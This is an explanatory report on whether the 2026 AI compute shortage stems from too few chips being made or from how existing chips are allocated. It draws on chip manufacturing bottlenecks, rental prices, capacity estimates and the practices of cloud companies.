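# Is the AI Compute Shortage a Problem of Supply or of Allocation?

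## What a compute shortage is and how chips reach their users

Compute is the computing power of specialised AI chips, which companies and researchers use to develop, train and run AI models. Leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want to buy more chips than they can get, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI. University researchers and governments make similar complaints.

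People who believe there is a compute shortage disagree about its cause. The supply diagnosis is that urgent uses of AI go short because factories cannot make enough chips soon enough. The allocation diagnosis is that enough chips exist for the most urgent uses, but those chips stand idle or do less urgent work. Others deny that there is any lasting shortage and say that some buyers just dislike the price. A government that accepts the supply diagnosis will want more factories, while one that accepts the allocation diagnosis may want a rule about who gets chips first. If the complaint is only about price, either policy could waste money.

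### How a chip is made

AI chips do simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, in enormous quantities. According to Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*, OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that became the industry's standard for comparison, can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. A typical data centre, with 100,000 H100s, could train GPT-4 in about 30 hours if every chip ran at that theoretical peak, though real training runs are much slower.

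Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei each design their own chips, and a leading chip takes a year or longer to design. One contractor, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), then makes the chips for all of them except Huawei, which US export controls cut off. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the manufacturing process. TSMC starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask and etch away part of the material underneath. They repeat this layer by layer, over hundreds of steps. The finished wafer holds many copies of the logic chip, the part that does the arithmetic. TSMC cuts them apart and discards the faulty ones.

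A logic chip also needs fast access to data, which it gets from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of memory chips stacked and wired vertically. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it, and it is the most expensive component of an AI chip. The last big step is advanced packaging, which joins the logic chip and memory into one unit. TSMC does most of this too, using a method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), in which the logic chip and its memory stacks sit side by side on a thin base that carries signals between them. An H100 has one logic chip with six stacks around it. Other firms then mount the packages on boards, the boards in servers and the servers in racks. The supply diagnosis starts from the fact that output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps.

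Making and installing chips also takes time. Epoch AI assumes in its chip supply estimates that a manufacturer uses the logic wafer about 12 weeks before the finished chip is sold, and the memory and packaging capacity about 8 weeks before. Installation adds to this. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that it needed about three months after receiving hardware to start earning money from it. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). So even if every factory had a free slot, which is far from the case, a new order would take roughly four to six months to become working compute.

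### From the factory to the user

Many of the heaviest users of AI chips do not buy them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent it from cloud companies, which buy chips in bulk, house them in data centres and sell access over the internet. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

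Small customers can rent chips by the hour, at a price per "GPU-hour" (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip Nvidia sells). Large customers usually sign a contract for a block of chips, often for years. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of its competitor xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100s' worth of compute, and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year. Such a contract gives the owner a predictable income and the tenant a guaranteed supply. It also makes the chips unavailable to hourly customers, even when the tenant isn't using them.

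Other chips never reach a market. The largest cloud companies rent some of their hardware to customers, supply some to their own AI laboratories, and use some to run products such as search and the systems that choose which advertisements and posts people see, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The split is unclear, though Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Managers inside the company decide that split, and outside customers cannot bid for the other half. These decisions matter for explaining who goes short, because five American companies own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

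### How much compute the world has

Chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them is misleading, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by an H100's and multiply the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

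On this measure, chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The number of physical chips was also about 20 million, by coincidence. Fewer were running because of the delay between sale and installation. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at that date if the delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts worldwide capacity at 20.2 million on 31 March 2026.

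Total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, which counts all chips sold up to each date. The starting point was about 12 million H100-equivalents, which implies that roughly 31 million had been sold by the middle of 2026.

These figures are rough estimates because chip companies do not consistently publish their sales. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end of most error ranges is about twice the low end. The totals leave out chips from smaller designers and still count chips that owners have retired.

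H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic and ignore memory, which matters for inference, the work of running a finished model for its users, because the chip often waits for data. Li's other figure, the 4.6-fold growth in the title, is for capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) and takes memory and the links between chips into account. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the modelled agent capacity of the older H200, a far bigger gap than the one in peak speed. In a check with a real AI model, Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. Even so, H100-equivalents alone probably understate how fast the supply of AI services has grown.

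### Scarcity, shortage and misallocation

In everyday speech, "shortage" covers several conditions with different remedies. The most general is scarcity. A good is scarce when people would use more of it if it were free, which is true of nearly everything useful, from housing to nurses' time. Compute is scarce at 31 million H100-equivalents and would probably still be scarce at 300 million.

In a shortage, buyers who are willing to pay the going price cannot get the quantity they want. A shortage lasts only if something stops the price from rising to the level at which demand matches supply. Sometimes sellers themselves hold the price down. In late March 2026, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models were hitting five-hour usage limits within 20 minutes. Lennart Heim, a policy researcher who formerly led compute work at the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, discussed the episode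 in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* He expects companies to raise prices eventually, but thinks that for now they prefer limits, so that everybody gets some access.

Those subscribers faced a shortage in the strict sense, because they had paid the going price and could not get the amount they wanted. But their shortage is weak evidence that the world has too few chips. The limits fall mostly on flat-rate monthly plans, where ten times the use costs the company about ten times as much and brings in no extra revenue. Even a seller with plenty of chips would have to cap such a plan somewhere.

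Misallocation means that a chip would be worth more to someone else than to the person who has it now. Shortage and misallocation can each occur without the other. If the price rises until every remaining bidder gets the chips it asks for, the shortage is over, but someone with a valuable use for them may have dropped out because they couldn't afford the price. During a shortage, the available chips may still happen to be with the people who can do the most with them.

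There isn't enough of a scarce good for every use, so it has to be allocated by some method. Much of the disagreement between the two main diagnoses is about which method to use.

Providers usually allocate hourly rentals by price, which favours whoever can pay most. GPU-hour prices rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and some users will have cut back as a result. A queue favours those who ask early or can afford to wait, so it works badly in emergencies. Long contracts favour customers who foresaw their needs and could commit money years ahead. A quota is a fixed quantity that someone in authority assigns to a user or programme. Claude's usage limits and a manager's decision to give a research team 5,000 chips both work like small private quotas. A priority rating is a government mark on an order that obliges the supplier to fill it before others. Ratings don't limit the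 total ordered, so if officials issue them for more chips than exist, the holders must still queue among themselves.

Several of these methods usually operate at once. A cloud company may commit most of its chips to long contracts, keep some for its own engineers and rent out the rest by the hour. A newcomer who sees only the hourly price gets a misleading idea of how many chips there are.

### What counts as urgent

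An urgent use is one whose value to society falls sharply if it is delayed, regardless of how much its user can pay. For example, a forecast of where a hurricane will hit land is useless once the hurricane has landed. Training a better system for choosing advertisements may earn far more money, but most of it could still be earned if the training were delayed by a month.

The definition has two parts, how much a use is worth and how fast that worth declines with delay, and people dispute both. If the user cannot pay, there is no market price to go by, so somebody has to estimate the value. The estimate often comes from the applicant, who has an incentive to inflate it. The rate of decline is no easier to agree on. A search for new drugs may seem able to wait a month, except to patients who will die in that month. An AI company can argue that a month's delay would give a foreign rival the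 lead, and a defence ministry might agree while a hospital would not. A user's ability to pay does not show how urgent the use is, since a rich user may have an urgent need and a poor one may have a project that can wait.

### An example with 100 chips

A small invented market illustrates the difference between the diagnoses. It has 100 identical chips and three would-be users. An AI lab wants 40 chips, each worth $5 an hour to it. An advertising company wants 80, each worth $3 an hour to it. A team that models emergencies needs 10. Its work is worth $20 an hour per chip to society, but the team can pay only $2 an hour per chip.

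Suppose the cloud company first charges $2. The three buyers want 130 chips in total and only 100 exist, so there is a shortage of 30, and who misses out depends on who came first. The company then raises the price to $3. The modelling team drops out, the lab takes its 40, and the advertiser takes the remaining 60. The advertiser would accept 20 more, but a chip is worth exactly $3 to it, so it loses nothing by going without them. The higher price has ended the shortage, although no factory has made another chip and the modelling team, which has the most valuable use for chips, gets none.

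Adding ten chips would create $30 of value an hour, because they would all go to the advertiser as the next-highest bidder. Moving ten of the existing chips from the advertiser to the modelling team would cost the advertiser $30 an hour but create $200 of value for society, a net improvement of $170 an hour.

| Chips | Who goes first | Lab | Advertiser | Modelling team | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
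| 100 | Highest bidder | 40 | 60 | 0 | $380 |
| 110 | Highest bidder | 40 | 70 | 0 | $410 |
| 100 | Modelling team, then highest bidder | 40 | 50 | 10 | $550 |
| 120 | Highest bidder | 40 | 80 | 0 | $440 |
| 130 | Highest bidder | 40 | 80 | 10 | $640 |

More supply eventually helps the modelling team, but only after everyone who can outbid it has bought all the chips they want. The market must grow to 130 chips before the team gets all ten. In practice that number would rise, because the lab and the advertiser would look for new uses for chips as they became cheaper.

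The $170 gain depends on the team's work being worth $20 per chip, a value nobody in the market can observe. Moving the chips is an improvement as long as the work is worth more than $3 per chip. If officials have misjudged the value and it is really $2, the same transfer loses $10 an hour. Officials could also bring about the transfer with a subsidy instead of an order. Slightly more than $1 per chip, or a little over $10 an hour in all, would let the team outbid the advertiser for the ten chips it needs.

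If the emergency required 130 chips instead of ten, the problem would be one of supply. Officials could take every chip from the lab and the advertiser and still be 30 short. If the model could run only at full size, they would have shut down two businesses and still be unable to run it. No priority rule could substitute for more chips. But those chips would have to exist before the emergency started, or the emergency would have to last long enough for a factory to make them and a data centre to install them.

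## The case that too few chips are made

The case for a supply shortage rests on how long it takes to make more chips. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, published in May 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case that chip production has become the binding constraint on AI, meaning the input that runs out first. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it for AI, but they could not buy enough chips because the few factories able to make them were full and new ones take years to build.

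CNAS supports this with statements that executives made between October 2025 and April 2026. Cloud companies, AI labs, chip designers and manufacturers all described the same shortage. Their agreement is some evidence, but they aren't neutral. A long queue of customers helps a manufacturer's share price, and a lab would rather blame an outage on a chip shortage than on its own engineering. The companies' decisions about orders, prices and factories are better evidence.

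### Wafers, memory and packaging

According to CNAS, the input in shortest supply in early 2026 was logic wafers, especially those made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process. (The number labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are newer.) Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's TPUv7 both depend on that process. TSMC was using about 70 per cent of its 3-nanometre capacity in early 2025. By the end of the year it was using nearly all of it, and at times it exceeded the planned maximum, partly by postponing maintenance. In November 2025 C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said demand for the company's advanced processes was about three times what it could make.

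That ratio probably overstates the gap, since customers who expect their orders to be cut have a reason to ask for too much. TSMC's refusals are stronger evidence of a shortage. Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked for extra capacity and TSMC turned them down, and Google reportedly could not secure enough to meet its 2026 production target. A few years earlier, smartphones used far more advanced wafers than AI did, so AI companies could outbid phone makers for their production slots. But the computing power of each year's new AI chips has been more than tripling, and on some production lines other customers now have little capacity left for AI companies to take. Customers have already booked TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, and they booked all of its planned fourth Arizona factory before construction had begun.

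TSMC's wafers are in shortage in the strict sense, because the company charges less than the price at which demand would match supply. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive it (transcript of *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

Memory is the next constraint. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones, laptops and servers. A memory maker that switches production to HBM therefore gives up three or four gigabytes of DRAM for every gigabyte of HBM it gains. Each new generation of AI chip also carries more HBM than the last. Manufacturers used to offset rising demand by fitting more memory onto every wafer, but CNAS notes that density improvements have stalled over the past decade.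 Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600 per cent in 2025. Analysts expected the shortage and the price rises to shrink the 2026 market for personal computers by 11 per cent and for smartphones by 13 per cent.

By October 2026 some customers were redesigning their products to use less HBM, moving from stacks of 12 memory chips to stacks of eight. Nvidia was rumoured to be among them. SK Hynix's managers said on an earnings call that these customers wanted to build more AI chips from a limited quantity of memory (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Larger memory chips in the newer stacks make up for much of the loss, but customers would have no reason to accept shorter stacks if they were only padding their orders.

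Packaging has been the bottleneck before, in 2023, when TSMC's CoWoS lines held back the whole industry. TSMC then expanded them so much that by early 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis called them "tight but easing". Even then, a lack of CoWoS capacity reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 output from four million chips to three million. The easing didn't last, and in July Wei said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed a competing method, EMIB-T, because TSMC earns most of its money from wafers and would sell more of them if someone else could package the chips. *Sold Out* (2026), an AI Central newsletter article from the same month, reports that TSMC had no CoWoS capacity left to sell for the rest of the year.

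If TSMC had doubled its packaging capacity in early 2026, it would still have lacked the 3-nanometre wafers to use it. A subsidy for one step of production can therefore leave total output almost unchanged, which is a risk for any government that pays for factories because it thinks too few chips are made.

### Why chips replaced power as the limit

A finished chip is useless without a building to house it and electricity to run it. In 2024 and 2025, power was the most common limit on new AI capacity. CNAS dates the shift from power to chips to 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that February that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was now chips again.

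TSMC's factories ran out of spare capacity during 2025, so AI chip output could no longer grow just by filling empty slots or displacing phone chips. Wei told analysts in January 2026 that the large cloud companies had planned their power supply five to six years earlier and that TSMC's wafers were now the main bottleneck, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. By April there were not enough chips to fill the data centres under construction, as Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis pointed out in The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*.

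The change did not reach every company at once. In late 2025 Microsoft still named energy as its main concern, while OpenAI's executives were naming chips a few months later. A company's compute is limited by the number of chips it has or the number it can power, whichever is smaller. Suppose one company has sites for 100,000 chips but a contract for only 60,000, and another has sites for 60,000 but a contract for 100,000. The first is short of chips and the second is short of power, and both can truthfully say they are short of compute. If the second transferred its surplus to the first, the two could run 40,000 more chips between them. So chips can be badly allocated even when too few are made.

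One constraint can also cause another. If a company expects to run out of power, it orders fewer chips. Manufacturers then see less demand and build less capacity, so there are too few chips when more power becomes available.

Power could become the limit again. By June 2026, builders had started on only half of the American data centres due to open that year, according to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026). According to one count in The Economist, local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed American projects worth $156 billion in 2025. TSMC was worried enough to send staff to check American construction sites and their electricity supply. But Wei said in October that the cloud companies were well prepared and that demand still exceeded supply, as 聯合新聞網's *台積前進德州 魏哲家證實已派團隊評估設廠* reports. The biggest cloud companies may be better prepared than the smaller developers.

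### Why factories respond slowly

High prices are increasing chip production, as they normally do, but with a long delay. CNAS says a chip factory, or fab, takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. Much of that time goes into the clean rooms, where a speck of dust can ruin a chip. According to Wei, it takes more than five years to get from starting to develop a new process to high-volume production.

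The supply of chips in 2026 depends on how much manufacturers invested several years earlier, and they invested cautiously. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and spending on AI chips rose sharply soon afterwards. Yet TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in both 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022. The memory makers were losing money on memory at the time.

Manufacturers had reasons for this caution. Early in the pandemic, carmakers and electronics companies cancelled chip orders, then found no capacity left when their sales recovered. Chipmakers expanded too much to meet the rush and ended up with idle factories and large losses. Memory makers have been through many such cycles. There were more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, and three main ones survive. In January 2026 Wei admitted he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and said careless expansion would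 be a disaster for TSMC.

The Economist compared the planned 2026 capital spending of the five big cloud companies with that of about 50 of the largest makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers, networking gear and cooling equipment. The cloud companies' spending was up 190 per cent from 2024, from $234 billion to $677 billion, while the suppliers' was up about 45 per cent, from $153 billion to $223 billion. The gap is large, though some difference is to be expected because the cloud companies also spend on land and buildings and pay higher prices for the same parts. TSMC's capital spending fell as a share of its sales, from about half in 2022 to a third in 2026.

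Manufacturers have since become more willing to invest, though they remain cautious. In July, TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. In October it raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44 per cent but left the budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026) reports that SK Hynix plans to build the shells of its new factories early, then open the clean rooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires. This lets the company expand faster if the boom continues without buying machines it may not need. It also means a factory on its list of projects may produce much less than its size suggests.

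In the short term, TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment in Taiwan to 3-nanometre work and getting more wafers out of its existing lines. Larger additions will come later, from new fabs. A new 3-nanometre fab in the Taiwanese city of Tainan should begin mass production in the first half of 2027 and another there in the first half of 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). TSMC's second Arizona fab should start in the third quarter of 2027, and Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* gives 2028 for one in Japan. Elon Musk aims to begin volume production at his planned Terafab complex in Texas in the second half of 2028, though he concedes that the date is very uncertain, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

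Getting a chip from wafer to working server also takes several months, so the Arizona fab will add little usable compute before 2028. A government that decided in December 2026 to pay for a new fab would be unlikely to get chips from it before the end of 2028, even if construction took only two years. The best-supported part of the supply diagnosis is that output cannot rise quickly to meet unplanned demand, which is true whether or not the executives' forecasts are right.

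### Old chips that cost more to rent

The rent for Nvidia's H100 chip has been rising, even though two newer generations of Nvidia chips have followed it. An AI chip's rent should fall as it ages, because newer chips offer more performance for the money. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that hardware delivers around 30 per cent more performance per dollar each year, so the owner of an old chip would have to cut its rent by about 23 per cent a year to match the value of newer chips.

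In the year to autumn 2026, the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose by 60 per cent, to roughly double what it would have been had it followed the trend. The 60 per cent figure is the latest and comes from SemiAnalysis, via a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Newer chips also rose in price. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026) gives a price for Nvidia's Blackwell generation from Ornn's index, and CNAS cites a separate index from Silicon Data for the B200, a Blackwell chip.

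| Chip | Period | Change in rent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | November 2025 to April 2026 | up about 30% | The Economist |
| H100, one-year contract | Year to autumn 2026 | up 60% | SemiAnalysis, in Hindustan Times |
| B200 | January to mid-March 2026 | about $4.40 to $5.04 an hour, up 15% | Silicon Data, in CNAS |
| Blackwell, spot price | February to April 2026 | $2.75 to $4.08 an hour, up 48% | Ornn, in The Decoder |

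The two Blackwell price series differ by about a dollar an hour, so neither is a reliable guide to what a particular customer would pay. But all four series rise, including the two for a four-year-old chip.

Rental terms also became harsher. Towards the end of 2025, CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20 per cent and began requiring smaller customers to sign for three years instead of one. By autumn 2026, cloud companies often wanted as much as 30 per cent of the money upfront, and some asked startups to find a guarantor. An index of hourly prices does not include the cost of these stricter terms.

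High rents are good evidence that chips available to rent are scarce. They are weaker evidence that the world's total stock is too small, because chips reserved by large customers are no longer on offer. If a big lab reserves another 100,000 H100s, the rent on the remaining ones will rise whether the lab runs its new chips constantly or leaves half of them switched off.

### Demand for tokens and the capacity to produce them

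Another test of the diagnosis is how much AI work the existing chips could do. AI models read and write text in tokens, chunks that are often a little shorter than a word. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's chips could produce per second and compares that with demand.

Epoch AI took the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which represent roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI compute, and supposed that they all did nothing but run one large open model, Kimi K2.6. A chip can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace. For a rack of 72 GB200s answering *B* users at a time, each with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, the simplified calculation is:

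- arithmetic: 1.5 × *B* milliseconds
- moving data: 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds

The rack spends the 869 milliseconds repeatedly reading the AI model from memory, and each read serves all the users. Adding users therefore raises the rack's output until there are about 869 of them. Beyond that, the speed of arithmetic limits output, and more users only slow each other down. Epoch AI then adjusted its calculation to match 111 test runs on real hardware, which cut the estimated output of a rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

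Across all 3.4 million chips, this comes to about 20 billion output tokens a second for the 8,000-token prompts. Longer prompts reduce the total, so the same chips can look abundant or scarce depending on how people use them. The total is 6 billion with prompts of 25,000 tokens, typical of AI agents that write software, and 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens, which a long programming session can easily reach.

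Demand is harder to measure, but one estimate that Epoch AI uses is that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second. The chips could have handled that at the two shorter lengths. However, many of them were training models or running experiments, and some leading models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6 and need more compute per token. Even so, the estimate leaves open the possibility that compute was short in 2026 partly because of how its owners chose to use it.

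The growth rates give the supply diagnosis more support. Epoch AI estimates that capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed has been growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and worldwide. If both rates continued, the fourfold margin for short prompts would disappear in about 15 months and the thin margin for medium ones in about two months. Demand for long prompts could exceed capacity sooner. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple do, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times the capacity for the longest prompts.

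The gap looks somewhat smaller if capacity keeps growing at the 4.6-fold rate that Li found for agents' work. The margin for short prompts would then last about 21 months. The tenfold growth in demand is also a raw count of tokens, with one from a tiny model counted the same as one from the largest. Spending on compute is growing more slowly, by about fourfold a year at Anthropic, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and about threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). But the labs can't buy chips that aren't available, so these figures may understate how much they want to buy.

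### The order books in late 2026

TSMC's results for the third quarter of 2026 set another record, with net profit up 69 per cent from a year earlier to nearly $24 billion. Wei said that demand was "still far above our capability today to supply", according to KSAT's *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026). The company has nearly 20 chipmaking and packaging plants in development and expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027. On 23 November Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, told a meeting of finance and industry representatives that the industry's growth had not changed, as DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) reports under a headline about continuing shortages of advanced capacity. His remark adds little to the October results, because Taiwan's premier had called the meeting to shore up confidence in the economy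 after a run of doubts about AI in the markets.

The memory makers' figures are more extreme. SK hynix kept 80 per cent of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit (SK hynix, 2026). Its DRAM prices rose by a high-twenties percentage in that quarter (Hardwareluxx, *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden*, 2026), yet customers were still asking for more than twice the HBM it could supply. Micron's customers have already contracted for more than 75 per cent of its deliveries in the 2027 financial year, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg.

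SK Hynix also described its DRAM and HBM as "effectively sold out" through 2029, as reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). Its signed contracts, with 14 large customers, cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The rest of the claim depends on orders still under negotiation. The contracts are still a serious obstacle to a newcomer who needs memory next year, but they leave more capacity uncommitted than "sold out" implies.

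Forecasts for later years deserve less weight. In April Wei expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027. In July he would not guarantee that TSMC would still be short at the end of 2027, but he predicted strong demand until 2029 or 2030, with a possible dip along the way. SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. Memory makers have misjudged their market many times, and the factories now under construction could produce another glut if AI spending slows.

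The outlook for 2027 is more certain, because most of that year's capacity already exists or is close to completion, and much of it has a buyer. Wei said in July that TSMC checks the buildings, locations and racks of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips won't end up in storage. These checks can confirm that a customer has somewhere to install a chip, but not how heavily the chip will be used. A company with idle chips may order as many new ones as a company with none to spare. Some AI companies sign for more capacity than they need because they fear running short later, according to the Wall Street Journal article. Several startups have had to resell compute they reserved for a surge of customers that never came.

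## The case that chips are in the wrong hands

People who think the shortage is a problem of allocation can accept that TSMC's factories may stay full through 2027. They think that who gets the chips matters more than how many there are. Their strongest argument is that the users who go short want very little compared with what already exists. A government that wanted to give 10,000 university researchers 16 H100s each would need 160,000 chips, about half a per cent of the compute that designers had sold by the middle of 2026, and about half of the single data centre that Anthropic rented from xAI.

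Vipra and Myers West (2023) made an early version of the argument in *Computational Power and AI*, a guide for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. They agreed that chips were scarce but stressed the power that scarcity gives to the few firms that control them. That control affects "who can build AI, what kind of AI gets built, and who profits". Sherman (2026), in *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle*, more bluntly blames hoarding for startups' failure to get compute. Sherman works for io.net, which sells computing power and would gain if customers believed this.

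### Who owns compute and who uses it

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own most of the world's AI compute. Their combined share rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Google alone had about a quarter. These companies rent out much of their hardware, so their share measures how much compute they allocate, not how much they use.

The best-supplied users are five American AI developers. Epoch AI estimates how much compute each had in December 2025 for research, training and running its models.

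| Developer | Middle estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) often estimates their holdings from electricity capacity and spending. Its estimates are least certain for Google and Meta, whose labs share hardware with the rest of the company.

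The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38 per cent of the world's running compute on the higher estimate of 16 million and 51 per cent on the lower estimate of 12 million. The sum leaves out chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which may add another 5 percentage points. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's compute, which seems right, though the margin is narrow.

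The rest goes to smaller AI developers, to companies running models that anyone can download, and to AI for images, sound, robotics and biology. Some of it ranks posts and advertisements, which outside analysts thought took up about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, so if half had still gone to ranking, it would have used nearly as much compute as Anthropic had in total. The true figure was probably lower, because some of those chips were not yet installed and Meta had begun moving compute to its AI lab. Meta credits its recommendation systems with much of a 30 per cent rise in the time people spend on Instagram videos.

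Video ranking is the best example for the allocation view, because it could free chips for more urgent uses. Meta could rank its feed with a smaller model and accept that people would watch a little less, though it couldn't postpone the ranking, since the feed has to appear when somebody opens the app.

The big labs' share is also growing. Each year, OpenAI has quadrupled its compute while the world's total has roughly tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 per cent of the total and both grew at OpenAI's pace, they would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years. Epoch AI names these two labs as the most likely cause of the 30 per cent rise in hourly chip rents in early 2026.

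### How cloud companies choose their customers

Price alone doesn't decide who gets a chip, even at the start of the supply chain. According to CNAS, TSMC reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even at a lower price.

Cloud companies also favour some customers over others. In April 2026, The Information's *Microsoft Tightens Grip on GPUs, Pressuring AI Customers* reported that Microsoft and other providers were diverting Nvidia chips to their own teams and biggest customers. Smaller firms had to compete for the rest at higher prices. *算力 “阶级森严”?* (2026), a summary of that reporting by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes Microsoft's three tiers of customers. About 1,000 of the biggest spenders get chips first, followed by customers who spend less but still have their own sales representative. The third tier is the smallest firms,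 which distributors handle on Microsoft's behalf.

Microsoft also required customers who wanted Nvidia's Blackwell chips to rent at least 1,000 of them for at least a year, Exame's *Startups sufocadas* (2026) reports. At the $2.80 to $3.70 an hour per chip that one startup paid elsewhere, this would cost between $25 million and $32 million. Customers waited weeks or months even for older Nvidia chips, and Microsoft told its staff to expect long waits until at least the end of 2026.

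Such a minimum can exclude a customer willing to pay the hourly price. In 2025 a startup backed by the investment firm Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for two months and couldn't find a suitable contract, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. Under Microsoft's Blackwell terms, it would have had to rent about 50 times as many GPU-hours as it needed.

Microsoft is strict about idle chips, at least with small customers. It tracks how much pay-as-you-go customers and startups on free credits use their GPUs, and may withdraw access if the servers sit idle for a few hours. But a company that has reserved 1,000 chips for a year pays for them whether it uses them or not, and the reported policy doesn't mention taking them back.

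Inside the largest companies, access to chips depends on managers and sometimes on founders. Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer in 2024. He later told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process and moves compute to projects he thinks are important. Meta considered supplying chips to Anthropic and decided against it for the time being. Anthropic was presumably willing to pay, but it competes with Meta, so the refusal doesn't prove that Meta had a better use for the chips.

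### Startups and universities

Startups are the most vocal of those who say they can't get chips. Krea, which makes image-generation models and has raised $83 million, rented several hundred Blackwell chips for six months in autumn 2025 at $2.80 an hour each. Several cloud companies were competing for its business at the time, according to the South Korean site Digital Today. When Krea wanted more chips the following spring, some sales representatives stopped answering, and others demanded much higher prices and a three-year commitment. Krea eventually signed for one year at $3.70, a 32 per cent increase. Since it did get the chips, its experience is better evidence of rising prices than of exclusion.

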